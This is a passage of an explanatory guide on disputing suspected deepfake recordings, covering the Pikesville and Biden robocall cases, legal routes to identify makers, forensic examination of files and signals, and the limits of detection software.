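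Eiswert never returned to Pikesville as principal. The school system moved him to a middle school, and his lawsuit says he had no choice. He sued the school system, Darien and others in January 2025, and the case settled that October on undisclosed terms, The Banner reports. At Darien's sentencing, the judge said it was clear that Eiswert had not made the recording, but that many people would always see him differently. The clip also named a "Kathy", whom the public took to be Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal. She filed her own suit in June 2026, according to The Banner, alleging that the school system had failed to correct the record despite proof that the clip was fake.

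### The Biden robocall

Investigators could trace both the cloned voice and the phone calls in the New Hampshire robocall of January 21, 2024. President Biden did not need the trace to show the recording was fake, because his press secretary called it fake the next day and news outlets were already reporting it as an apparent imitation. An employee whose manager has a fake voice message in the employee's voice is rarely believed so readily.

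Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed noise and silence from the audio, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators, according to Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*. Four days after the calls, Pindrop reported a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, or from a system with similar components. A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs then traced the clip to a user and suspended the account. ElevenLabs required a credit card to clone a voice, so it also had a payment record.

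Pindrop was right about the tool, but one correct answer isn't enough to estimate how often its method errs. When reporters first gave ElevenLabs' own checker a recording of the phone call, it put the chance that the audio was synthetic or made with ElevenLabs at 2%. It reported an 84% match on the version Pindrop had cleaned. A low score from a company's checker on a compressed clip would therefore be poor evidence that the voice is really Owen's.

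The calls left a separate trail through the phone companies that carried them. They displayed the phone number of a New Hampshire Democrat's household that had nothing to do with the calls. But each phone company knows which company handed it a call, and an industry group that traces illegal calls found that Lingo Telecom had put some of these calls on the network. Lingo named Life Corp., and Life named its sister company Voice Broadcasting and that company's client, the political consultant Steve Kramer. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, cites a response from Life dated February 7, 17 days after the calls. Kramer had told the New Orleans magician who made the audio that nobody could trace the call because the displayed number was false.

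The magician went public on February 23, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. His emails with the script and audio files survived, as did records of the $150 his father had sent the magician through a payment app. These records identified who generated the voice and who ordered it.

Identifying Kramer did not settle his legal liability. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal counts in June 2025, although he admitted creating the calls. He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, to which the voter suppression law did not apply. The FCC fined him $6 million for the false caller ID, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. In November 2025, after he failed to appear in court, a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters and banned him from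 making such calls anywhere in the country. He told reporters he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

### What a private person can compel

Eiswert did not have to pay a lawyer to get Google's records, because police were investigating. Without a police investigation, a person in the United States usually has to sue "John Doe", a placeholder name for the unknown sender, and ask the judge for permission to send subpoenas before anyone has answered the lawsuit. US law protects anonymous speech, so many courts first require an attempt to notify the sender and some evidence that the claim is sound, as in *Dendrite v. Doe*, a leading New Jersey decision from 2001. This is awkward for Owen because the records he wants may be his best evidence that the clip is fake. His sworn denial is a start, and an expert's opinion would help.

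Google accepts private US requests only from or through certain California courts, and its policy is to notify the user before disclosing anything. A request should be specific. In one case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a man named Eshelman asked for the names registered to a Gmail account, the internet addresses that had accessed it, and the phone numbers connected with it. He could not ask for the emails themselves, because federal law generally bars email companies from giving private litigants the contents of messages without consent.

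Google may provide only an IP address, and getting a name from it takes a second subpoena, to the internet provider. The two subpoenas often take several months, and longer if the user objects. Filing a federal lawsuit costs about $400, but legal fees can easily reach several thousand dollars, and far more if the request is contested. Many US states allow only a year to sue for defamation, and suing an unidentified "John Doe" does not always pause that deadline.

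In England, the usual route is a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1973 House of Lords decision. It requires a company that became mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose who was responsible. The applicant has to show that there was arguably a wrong, that they need the information to seek redress, and that the company can probably supply it. They don't have to sue an unnamed defendant first. They normally pay the company's costs as well as their own, though they may recover both from the wrongdoer later. Even an unopposed application can cost thousands of pounds and take weeks or months. Since 2022, English courts have had clearer powers to allow these applications against companies abroad, but enforcing an order there is harder. Someone who plans to sue in England can also ask a US federal court to order disclosure from an American company.

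Some steps are free. Owen's employer can search its own network logs and email system without anyone's permission, as the school system could in Pikesville. Owen can also write immediately to the email company and the likely voice-cloning companies, asking them to preserve their records, though a private letter may not oblige them to. He should do this before any subpoena, because the notice sent to the user would also alert the maker, who could then delete evidence.

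Owen could also ask a voice-cloning company to confirm that its tool produced the clip, and let it withhold the customer's name. That would give the manager nearly everything he needs while revealing much less about the user. Some companies can check for a watermark, a hidden signal that their tool puts in its output. The company may still refuse, as ElevenLabs did when reporters asked it about the robocall, and Owen would then need a court order again.

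### Where the trail ends

If the forger ran a downloadable voice model, such as Qwen's, on their own computer, no outside company has account records, payment details or a log of the script to hand over. The remaining evidence may be on the forger's computer or phone. Police can get a warrant to search those devices if they have a suspect. A private person generally has to identify and sue someone before a court will order an examination, and by then the files may be gone.

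The maker can also hide their identity when distributing the recording. A virtual private network (VPN) replaces the user's internet address with its own, and the VPN provider may keep no logs or be based in a country that ignores foreign court orders. Encrypted messaging services may hold little user data beyond a phone number, and a prepaid phone may not be traceable to a name.

Darien attached his own number to an anonymous account, and Kramer sent his instructions by email. Makers who avoid such mistakes are less likely to be named in the news, so the solved cases make tracing look easier than it is. If Owen's search ends at a VPN, his manager should not treat that as a sign that the clip is real. A careful forger and a careful whistleblower would hide in much the same way, so the search is about as likely to end there whether the clip is fake or real.

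## Forensic examination of the file and the signal

Even if Owen never learns who sent the clip, he can ask an examiner to test it. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication*, guidance for laboratories from a US working group on digital evidence, describes the aim as determining whether a recording is consistent with someone's account of how it was made. This is a narrower question than whether the recording is fake. An examiner can often show that a file is not what the person presenting it claims. Showing that the voice is synthetic is harder, and proving that a recording is genuine is close to impossible.

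### The native file and the device

The examiner first asks whether this is the file the device originally saved and who has held it since. They also ask what make and model of device recorded it, on what date, in what room, and who was there, and whether the laboratory can borrow the device. They can then test the file against the answers. If the colleague who produced Ruth's video says he filmed it on his own phone from the doorway, the file should be structured like other videos from that model of phone, and the sound should fit that room. Owen's anonymous sender has said nothing about how the recording was made, so the examiner has almost no claims to test.

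SWGDE also warns examiners about information that could bias them. An examiner who knows that Ruth's job depends on the result may interpret an ambiguous trace in her favor, so her lawyer should send only the technical facts.

EDRM's *Detecting Deep Fakes* (2026), a guide for US lawyers, recommends demanding native files and, where necessary, a forensic examination of the device. The Law Gazette advises English lawyers to ask for original electronic files instead of printouts, scans or screenshots. The device may contain evidence that the file does not, such as earlier drafts or a cloning account like the one police found through Darien's phone. But a full copy of a phone exposes its owner's private life, so an honest colleague might refuse to hand it over. Ruth could propose that a neutral examiner copy only the video and the phone's records about it.

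### The custody recording of 2020

A custody dispute in a UK court, which newspapers reported in early 2020, shows how useful an original can be. The mother had denied the father, who lived in Dubai, access to their children. She offered a recording of a phone call in which he appeared to threaten her. According to Legal Cheek, he insisted he had never made the threat but agreed the voice "sounded precisely like him".

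His lawyer, Byron James, obtained the original audio file and studied its metadata. In *'Deepfake' audio evidence used in UK court to discredit Dubai dad*, James told Ryan that his side could show which parts of the recording someone had edited after the call. He said the mother had used software and online tutorials. Ryan understood that the court had already dismissed the recording as fake.

The court heard the case in private, so these details come from the father's lawyer and outsiders cannot check them against a judgment. James calls the recording a deepfake, but his account would also fit a real call that somebody had edited without AI. Either way, the father was lucky that there was an earlier file to compare with the exhibit. If someone made Owen's clip by typing a script into a cloning tool, the original file is the tool's output, which contains the same eight words.

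### File structure and metadata

An audio or video file usually begins with a header, which records the format and settings and sometimes the device and the time. Each recorder writes these entries in its own order, and editing software often rewrites the header when it saves a file. To look for such changes, the examiner makes test recordings on the same device, or another of the same model, and compares their structure with that of the disputed file.

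In an example from SWGDE, one party says a recording of a conversation is continuous, and the other says somebody paused the recorder and wants the recording excluded. The file's header contains the name and model of an Olympus recorder, in the same positions as in a test file from that model. When the laboratory cuts part of a copy in the editing program Adobe Audition and saves it, the Olympus entries disappear and the program's name appears. The disputed file has no such mark. Its time entries span 36 seconds, from 11:26:07 to 11:26:43, but it contains only about four seconds of sound and lists a 32-second pause. The sound has a break at about 2.7 seconds that resembles the break in a test recording the laboratory paused on purpose. The laboratory concludes that the file is consistent with an original recording from that model, with a pause in it. So the recorder was paused, but nothing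 suggests that anyone edited the file afterwards.

If Ruth's colleague swears that his video came straight from his phone but the header contains the name of an editing program, his account is wrong. The video could still be genuine, because he may have trimmed the first few seconds or converted the file to play on an office computer. Timestamps also need care, because a phone's clock can be wrong and many formats store universal time. A genuine video recorded in Chicago at 3:10 p.m. on March 3 could correctly have a universal time of 21:10 in its metadata.

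Clean metadata is weaker evidence than suspicious metadata, since free software can change the visible entries. SWGDE warns that someone may edit a recording elsewhere and put it back on the device before handing it over. Even more simply, someone could play a voice clone through a good loudspeaker and record it with a phone, which produces a true native file with correct metadata and time entries. An examiner might still notice the loudspeaker's effect on the sound, or the echo of a second room, but would find no sign of the fake in the file's structure.

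### What forwarding removes

Messaging apps and social platforms commonly compress the recordings people send and discard details such as the device model and location. SWGDE does not count a re-encoded copy as an original. An examiner can still study the copy's sound but cannot use it to analyze the original file format.

Compression also leaves traces, because it saves space by rounding. Suppose one app rounds every value to a multiple of 5, and a second app rounds the results to multiples of 3. The values 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 become 6, 9, 15, 21 and 24. A file that had gone through only the second app would also contain 3s, 12s and 18s, so their absence reveals the earlier compression. Real formats round the strengths of different frequencies, and examiners use statistics to look for the gaps.

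Traces of double compression mean that the file is not native. If the proponent has always said that the clip came through a group chat, the traces are expected whether or not the recording is genuine, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The traces count against a proponent who swears that the file never left the phone. If only one sentence in the recording has the extra compression, somebody may well have inserted it from another file.

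Copies made by filming a screen lose even more information. In June 2025 the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which gives journalists and fact-checkers access to forensic experts, received a clip of Israeli strikes on Tehran that someone had made by filming a monitor playing security footage. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* explains that each such re-recording strips metadata and obscures the traces that detectors rely on.

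Ruth should therefore ask her colleague to copy the file from the phone by cable, or to send it as a document, not as a video message. They can then compare hashes to check that the file didn't change during the transfer.

### Testing the sound and the picture

After checking the file structure, the examiner analyzes the recording's content. Each of the main tests needs different material, and a suspicious result from any of them can have an innocent explanation.

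| Test | What the examiner needs | Suspicious finding | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts | A copy with little compression | A sudden jump in the sound wave | A pause, or a call that briefly dropped |
| Background noise | Stretches between the words | Noise that repeats, or that breaks off in mid-sentence | The phone's noise reduction |
| Room echo | A test recording from the same room | Echo that does not suit the room, or that changes between words | The speaker turned away, or software removed the echo |
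| Lips and sound | A clear view of the mouth | Open lips on a "b", "m" or "p" | Low resolution or missing frames |
| Shadows | Sharp shadows of identifiable points | Shadows that no single lamp could cast | A second lamp, or a shadow point matched to the wrong part of the object |
| Perspective | Edges known to be parallel | Edges that do not meet at a common point | Lens distortion |

Software can find a crude cut by measuring how far the sound wave moves from each sample to the next. This test does little against a voice clone, which has no joins. Background sound, if there is any, can reveal more, since a song on a radio in the next room will skip if somebody removes a sentence. Owen's clip has no background sound. Raw output from a cloning tool would have none either, but many phones suppress noise automatically, so its absence is only weak evidence of cloning.

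A constant delay between lips and sound usually has an innocent cause. Wireless microphones add a delay, and so does distance: the voice of someone 17 meters from the microphone arrives about a twentieth of a second late. Lip movements that match some words but not others are more suspicious.

To test shadows, the examiner draws a line on the frame from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object that casts it, and repeats this for other objects. With a single lamp, all the lines should meet at the lamp's position, even if that lies outside the frame. The test can expose a fully generated scene but is much less useful against a face swap, because the room and most of the shadows are real.

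SWGDE tells examiners to run every test that applies and not to rely on any one of them. But the results aren't necessarily independent. A single burst of noise reduction could disturb the echo, the background and the sound wave at the same point in the recording, and an examiner who counts these as three separate findings overstates the evidence.

### Mains hum

Electricity grids run at about 50 cycles a second in much of the world and 60 in the Americas, but the frequency constantly drifts by tiny amounts as supply and demand change. The drift is the same across a connected grid at any instant. Mains equipment can leave it in a recording as a faint hum, and many cameras capture the flicker of electric lights, which is at twice the grid's frequency. An examiner extracts the drift from the recording and compares it with a log of the grid's frequency. If Ruth's video was recorded on the afternoon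 of March 3, its pattern should match the log for that afternoon.

Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, found that, contrary to their initial assumption, AI-generated video shows a flicker similar to the one mains lighting leaves in real footage, and just as prominent. The flicker is therefore evidence that a recording is genuine only if it matches the log of the power grid's frequency. In their tests, this matching separated true from false recording times perfectly. However, even their better extraction method got a usable trace from only 38% of recordings, and the usual method got one from 10%.

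A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that a recording is fake. Professional audio equipment rejects the hum, and a video shot outdoors or in dim light may have no measurable flicker. Matching usually takes minutes of recording, so Ruth's 40 seconds may be too short, and Owen's four seconds certainly are.

A match doesn't prove the footage is genuine either. If somebody put Ruth's face on footage filmed in that office on March 3, the flicker would still fit the log, because only the face would be fake. Wyton and Rehman therefore let strong evidence of a manipulated face override a good hum result. They do not cover a forger who adds genuine hum from the right grid and time. A clear match with some other date would help Ruth most, because it would contradict her colleague's account.

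### Why a voice comparison cannot clear Owen

Owen or his employer may consider hiring a forensic voice examiner. In an ordinary comparison, the examiner weighs two explanations, that the known person spoke on the disputed recording or that somebody else did. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the result depends on both how similar the voices are and how typical their shared features are. A shared unusual pronunciation of "s" supports a single speaker more strongly than a shared common accent does.

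A clone fits neither explanation, because the similarity is real but the person never said the words. The review therefore argues that examiners must now consider artificial generation as a separate explanation. Otherwise, a report can strongly support "Owen" over "another person" without considering Owen's explanation.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available systems. They set a speaker-verification model so strictly that it should accept only one wrong speaker in 10,000, but it accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. If the model would accept 95% of genuine recordings of the right person, a match would be only weak evidence against Owen, lowering a manager's estimate that his clip is fake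 from 20% to between 10% and 18%.

A mismatch could help Owen, though its value depends on how the examiner obtained it. Roegner, Werner and Braun (2026), in *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?*, made 60 clones of one German speaker and tested them with commercial software that forensic laboratories use. When they compared each clone with one genuine sample at a time, the software rejected all the clones from one cloning tool and 90% of those from the other. When they pooled four genuine samples, it rejected 50% of the first tool's clones and none of the second's. The examiner would have to explain why one procedure was right and the other wrong. The software correctly matched the speaker's genuine samples every time, but there were few such tests, and he had recorded the samples within three days. A genuine recording of someone shouting or with a cold might also fail to match.

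Examiners are still developing tests that could answer Owen's question. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025) finds that measurements of individual speech sounds can help to separate clones from the real speaker, while some broader measurements used in ordinary voice comparisons add little. Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes, who work in forensic speech science at the University of York, write in *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison* that forensic laboratories "currently lack robust processes to reliably detect deepfakes". They are building a method that combines human analysis with software, starting with recordings and clones of 16 speakers.

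### What the examiner's words mean

SWGDE allows three results for an audio file: consistent with an original, inconclusive, and inconsistent with an original. It tells examiners not to imply certainty except about known alterations or deletions. None of these results shows whether the speech is genuine, because a forwarded copy of a real remark may be inconsistent with an original, and a voice clone played through a loudspeaker and recorded on a phone may be consistent with one.

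ENFSI, the network of European forensic science institutes, recommended the likelihood ratio in a 2015 guideline. *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) covers how to express that number in words. The UK regulator's *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication* also has examiners weigh their findings under two opposing explanations and report a ratio in numbers or words. The first two columns below follow the example scale in ENFSI's guideline. The third shows how each result, if it favors a fake, would change an employer's initial estimate of 20% that a recording is fake.

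| Examiner's words | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak support | 2 to 10 | 33% to 71% |
| Moderate support | 10 to 100 | 71% to 96% |
| Moderately strong support | 100 to 1,000 | 96% to 99.6% |
| Strong support | 1,000 to 10,000 | 99.6% to 99.96% |
| Very or extremely strong support | Above 10,000 | Above 99.96% |

The words sound more cautious than the numbers, so a manager who reads "weak support" may put the report aside, even though a ratio of 8 would make a fake twice as likely as not. The examiner does not supply the last column, because under the guideline examiners report the strength of the findings, not an opinion on which side is right. Scales also differ between laboratories. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape*, from the US body that coordinates forensic standards, lists five kinds in use for voice evidence, from a plain yes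 or no to numerical ratios. Owen should ask which scale the examiner used and which two explanations it compares.

"Inconclusive" is a common answer for short, forwarded clips because they lack what many of the tests examine. It should not change the manager's estimate of the chance that the clip is fake. "No signs of editing" is easier to misread. If examiners would report this for 90 of 100 genuine clips like Owen's and for 70 of 100 clones, it lowers a 20% estimate only to 16%. Owen can ask the examiner to state in the report how often these tests would have detected a clone in a clip of this length and quality, or to say so if the examiner doesn't know.

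SWGDE's *Current Documents* still list the 2018 version of its audio guidance, although its video and image guidance dates from 2024 and 2025. The tests in the audio guidance were designed to reveal editing and re-encoding, and none is specifically for synthetic speech. The *Guidance* from IAFPA, the professional association for forensic phonetics, directs members to separate ENFSI manuals on speaker comparison and on the authenticity of digital audio.

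### Time and cost

Law360 puts the cost of an expert's analysis at tens of thousands of dollars. That is a reasonable warning for a contested US case, though a limited written opinion should cost much less. The time needed also varies widely. Eiswert says his union had an analysis within 48 hours, while police needed nine months to get into Darien's phone. Phonexia's *Inside Forensic Voice Comparison Techniques* says a manual voice comparison takes up to 15 hours of work, but Phonexia sells automated software and benefits if manual work looks slow. Makers of forensic software also benefit from publishing high accuracy figures, so an independent test on similar recordings deserves more weight.

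SWGDE tells examiners to decide, before they start, whether an authentication examination can answer the client's question. Owen should pay for only that assessment at first. He has four seconds of sound, no native file and no claimed recording device, so an honest examiner may well advise him against paying for a full examination. Ruth has a named colleague, a phone and a room that can be visited, so an examiner would have much more to work with in a full examination.

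## Detection software and how far to trust it

A detector is software that scores how likely a recording is to be synthetic. Owen's clip gives a forensic examiner very little to work with, so Owen will probably try a detector next. It doesn't need the native file, the recording device or the sender's cooperation, and some websites check a short clip for free within minutes. However, a manager who sees "92% AI" may wrongly conclude that there is a 92% chance the clip is fake.

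### How a detector learns

Developers train detectors on thousands of genuine clips and thousands of fakes, all labeled. An audio detector usually works on pieces a few seconds long. Many recent ones pass each piece through a large speech model, such as Meta's XLS-R, which has already learned the patterns of speech from hundreds of thousands of hours of unlabeled recordings. This model turns the piece into a list of numbers, and a smaller network turns the list into a score between 0 and 1. During training, the software repeatedly compares the scores with the labels and slightly adjusts the network to bring them closer. Developers train video detectors the same way on faces or whole frames, and some of these detectors also check whether the mouth movements match the sound.

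A detection network learns from clips labelled genuine or fake, and it uses whatever differences separate the two groups, which may have nothing to do with AI. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found that the genuine and fake clips in a popular training set differed in how much silence came before the first word. The length of that silence was enough to sort the clips with about 85% accuracy. A detector that had learned this shortcut would do well on test clips from the same collection but badly on a fake whose maker had added a natural pause.

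The operator picks a threshold and treats any clip that scores above it as fake. A higher threshold reduces the false alarm rate, the share of genuine recordings that the detector wrongly calls fake, but it also lets more fakes through. The score is not a reliable probability that the clip is fake, because it depends on the mix of clips in the training data, which may have been half fakes, and doesn't reflect anything Owen's manager knows about Owen or the sender. To use the result, the manager needs to know the share of fakes the detector flags and its false alarm rate, both at that threshold and on clips like this one.

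### From a score to a probability

Suppose a detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips, and it flags Owen's clip. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9. His manager initially put the chance that the clip was fake at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, so the new odds are 9 to 4 and the probability is about 69%. If poor audio changes the two rates to 70% and 30%, the ratio is only 2.3 and the probability is about 37%, though the detector could display "92% AI" in both cases.

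A verdict of "genuine" counts against Owen in the same way. The better detector would give that verdict wrongly for 10% of fakes and correctly for 90% of genuine clips, so the verdict would lower his manager's estimate of the chance that the clip is fake from 20% to less than 3%, even if Owen is innocent.

Researchers often summarize a detector by its equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among genuine recordings. For a manager who begins at 20%, it translates as follows:

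| Equal error rate | Likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict | Estimate after "fake" | Estimate after "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 96% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 83% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 50% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 37% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 27% | 14% |

The starting estimate matters as much as the detector. Hany Farid, one of the experts in the Pikesville case, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. A manager who started from one half would put the chance that the clip is fake at 90%, not 69%, after the better detector flagged it. But Farid's estimate is about widely viewed content, so it is a poor guide to a clip emailed to one manager.

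### Why accuracy drops outside the laboratory

Each speech generator leaves its own faint traces in the sound, and a detector learns the traces of the generators in its training data. A newer generator may leave different traces. Developers can collect its output and retrain the detector, but a person impersonated with it in the meantime gets a result from a detector that wasn't trained on that generator's output.

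Marek, Kawa and Syga (2024), in *Are audio deepfake detection models polyglots?*, found that detection accuracy varied considerably between languages and that training data in the target language was important. An accuracy figure from English recordings may not apply to someone impersonated in Tamil or Khmer.

Phone lines and messaging apps damage the evidence that detectors rely on. A traditional phone call carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 cycles a second, so any trace of AI above that range is lost. Compression discards quiet detail that listeners would not miss but a detector may need. It can also add distortions that may cause a detector to flag real speech as AI. Lost detail or added distortion may be why ElevenLabs' checker missed the Biden robocall in the phone recording but recognized it after Pindrop cleaned the audio.

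A forger can also remove traces deliberately, for instance by playing a clone through a loudspeaker and recording it again, which costs almost nothing. Müller, Kawa and colleagues tested this in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), using 109 loudspeaker and microphone combinations and six languages. The equal error rate of the best of six detectors rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. At that rate, a "fake" verdict would raise Owen's manager's estimate of the chance that the recording is fake to 53%, instead of 84%. Retraining the detector with simulated room echo lowered the error rate only to 11%.

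### What recent tests found

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) was the standard reference for a while. It is a collection of suspected fakes that people had come across on social media in 2024. Freely available detectors that had excelled on older test sets did far worse on it. The best commercial products were right about 89% of the time on audio and 78% on video.

Those figures are now out of date. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both released in 2025, gave the public fully generated video with matching speech. A detector that looks for the blended edge around a swapped face will find none in such a video. But developers also have far more fakes to train detectors on than they had in 2024.

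The accuracy of audio detectors depends heavily on how closely the test recordings resemble the training data. The organizers of ASVspoof, a long-running competition in detecting synthetic speech, reviewed entries from 53 teams in a 2026 paper on its fifth edition. The best entry that could use outside training data had an equal error rate of about 2.6%, and the best without it about 8.6%. Performance worsened when the fakes included deliberate attacks on the detector or had passed through newer compression methods that use neural networks. The competition took place in 2024, so these figures don't measure performance against more recent synthetic voices.

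Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a training set called *AUDETER* from more than 4,500 hours of synthetic speech. Existing detectors performed poorly on its fakes and raised many false alarms on human voices that were new to them. After training on the new set, detectors made about half as many errors, and one reached a 4.2% error rate on a well-known collection of celebrity and politician clips. That collection dates from 2022, however, and a clip made this month could still come from a generator that is missing from both sets.

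Gao, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) deliberately made *Perturbed Public Voices* a harder test. They cloned public figures' voices with recent tools, used scripts that suited each speaker, and added background noise and small changes meant to confuse detectors. On a combined measure of performance, 22 detectors trained on the usual data scored 43% lower. Detectors trained on the new recordings performed much better. Owen's clip is closer to these recordings than to the celebrity collection, except that it has no background noise.

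Video results are worse. Le, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Systematization and Benchmarking of Deepfake Detectors in a Unified Framework*, tested 16 leading detectors, and none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. One detector, trained on celebrity faces, was much less effective for people who weren't famous, a serious drawback for Ruth. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested detectors on political deepfakes that had circulated on social media since 2018. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all struggled, and simple alterations to a video were enough to mislead them.

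Many managers will ask a chatbot instead of using a detector. In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported tests of three chatbots on Sora videos without the visible watermark. Grok failed to recognize them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Newer models have replaced those versions, so the figures may well have changed. But if a chatbot misses 95% of fakes, a manager who thinks there is a 20% chance that a video is fake should lower that only to 19% when the chatbot says it looks real, even if the chatbot never flags a genuine video as fake.

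### When several detectors agree

Owen might run his clip through a second detector to confirm the first. If each detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are 81 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine clip. Two "fake" verdicts would then raise his manager's estimate of the probability that the clip is fake from 20% to 95%.

Different detectors usually make related mistakes. Many use the same public training sets and the same large speech model, so an odd microphone that causes an error in one will probably cause it in the next. Suppose one detector has flagged a clip, and a similar detector would also flag it 98 times in 100 if it is fake and 90 times in 100 if it is genuine. The second flag is then only about 1.1 times as likely for a fake clip as for a genuine one, so a manager who was 69% sure the clip was fake would become 71% sure.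 A detector that examined something else, such as the speaker's habits, would add more evidence.

*Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) describes a free, open-source detection tool that a Canadian team co-directed by Maura Grossman is building for people in the justice system. The tool combines the votes of several state-of-the-art algorithms. Grossman has tried it on two real cases, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to help. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they fit the wider pattern of good laboratory results that do not carry over to real cases. A split vote does at least show users that the result is uncertain, which a confident score from a single algorithm can hide.

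Owen also has to report every detector he tried. If he runs a genuine clip through ten detectors with unrelated mistakes, each with a 10% false alarm rate, there is a 65% chance that at least one will flag it as fake. Finding one detector that flags the clip therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and should raise his manager's estimate that the clip is fake to only 28%. The same correction applies if an opponent tries several detectors to find one that labels the clip genuine.

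### Models of one person

A person-specific model is a detector built from verified recordings of one person to test whether a new recording matches that person's habits. Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019). They noticed that politicians move in characteristic ways as they speak. Barack Obama, for example, tended to tilt his head down when he frowned over bad news. A face swap puts Obama's face on another person but keeps that person's own movements.

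Their software takes 20 measurements from every frame of a video. Sixteen are the strengths of small facial movements, such as raising an eyebrow or tightening the lips. The others are two rotations of the head, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips. Over a ten-second stretch, the software then calculates how closely each pair of measurements rises and falls together. The result is a correlation, which runs from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they move in step. Twenty measurements form 190 pairs:

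20 × 19 / 2 = 190

Each ten-second stretch therefore becomes a list of 190 numbers, which the software treats as a point in a space with 190 dimensions. Finally, the software draws a boundary around the region where the person's genuine clips fall. If a new clip falls outside that boundary, its movements do not fit that person.

The main advantage over a general detector is that developers can model a person's habits without using any fakes, so a new generator does not automatically defeat the model. Agarwal and colleagues built models of five American politicians, each from between about two and twelve hours of usable footage, and these detected several kinds of deepfake with at least 92% accuracy. But a person's habits change with the setting, and a model built from prepared speeches to a camera can fail on an interview in which the same person looks to one side. This weakness would matter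 in most private disputes.

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) describes a model of him built from more than eight hours of video in several settings. It adds arm and shoulder movements and vocal features to the facial ones, for a total of 40 measurements, and tracks how each of the 780 possible pairs varies together. The model separated Zelenskyy almost perfectly from other speakers and from deepfakes of him. To fool it, a forger would have to reproduce his face, gestures and voice, and the way they move together.

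Later methods need less footage of the person. Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection*, trained a network on thousands of other people so that it learned the general differences between people as they talk. The network tests a new video by comparing the face and voice with a small set of genuine videos of the person, without further training. The result for Ruth would therefore depend on how well what the network learned from other people applies to her.

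For audio alone, *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (Salvi, Negroni and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that divides genuine recordings into individual speech sounds and builds a profile of how the person produces each one. It then compares each sound in a disputed recording with that profile. The method was about as accurate as comparing whole recordings and was less affected by poor conditions. It can also show a manager which sounds failed to match. The work on segmental speech features mentioned earlier is consistent with these results. For video, *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (Norman and Farid, 2025) describes a method that looks for unnatural patterns in the measurements face-recognition software uses to tell people apart. Norman and Farid tested it on previously unseen generators.

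### Could a private person supply the recordings?

Ruth could probably provide enough genuine footage of herself. She is a sales director who presents on recorded video calls, so her employer's system may hold dozens of hours of her, more than Boháček and Farid had of Zelenskyy. The recordings are also dated, and her employer can confirm they are genuine. But almost all of them show her seated, close up, looking at a laptop, while the disputed video shows her in a meeting room from the doorway.

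The kind of footage used to build the model could make a large difference. Suppose a model built from footage of meetings would flag 80% of fakes of Ruth and 5% of genuine videos. A fake would then be 16 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine video, and a "fake" verdict would raise her employer's estimate that the video is fake from 20% to 80%. If a model built from video calls flags the same share of fakes but also 40% of genuine meeting-room videos, because she moves differently on her feet, the ratio is only 2 and the estimate rises to 33%. Ruth would therefore do better to look for footage of herself in meetings, even if it is only an hour from a conference. Forty seconds would provide at most four separate ten-second stretches, and fewer if her face is not visible throughout.

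Owen has less to compare. Even if voicemails, recorded calls and family videos give him an hour or more of his own speech, the disputed clip contains fewer than 30 speech sounds. Several of them occur only once, and a single strange "v" could also occur in real speech.

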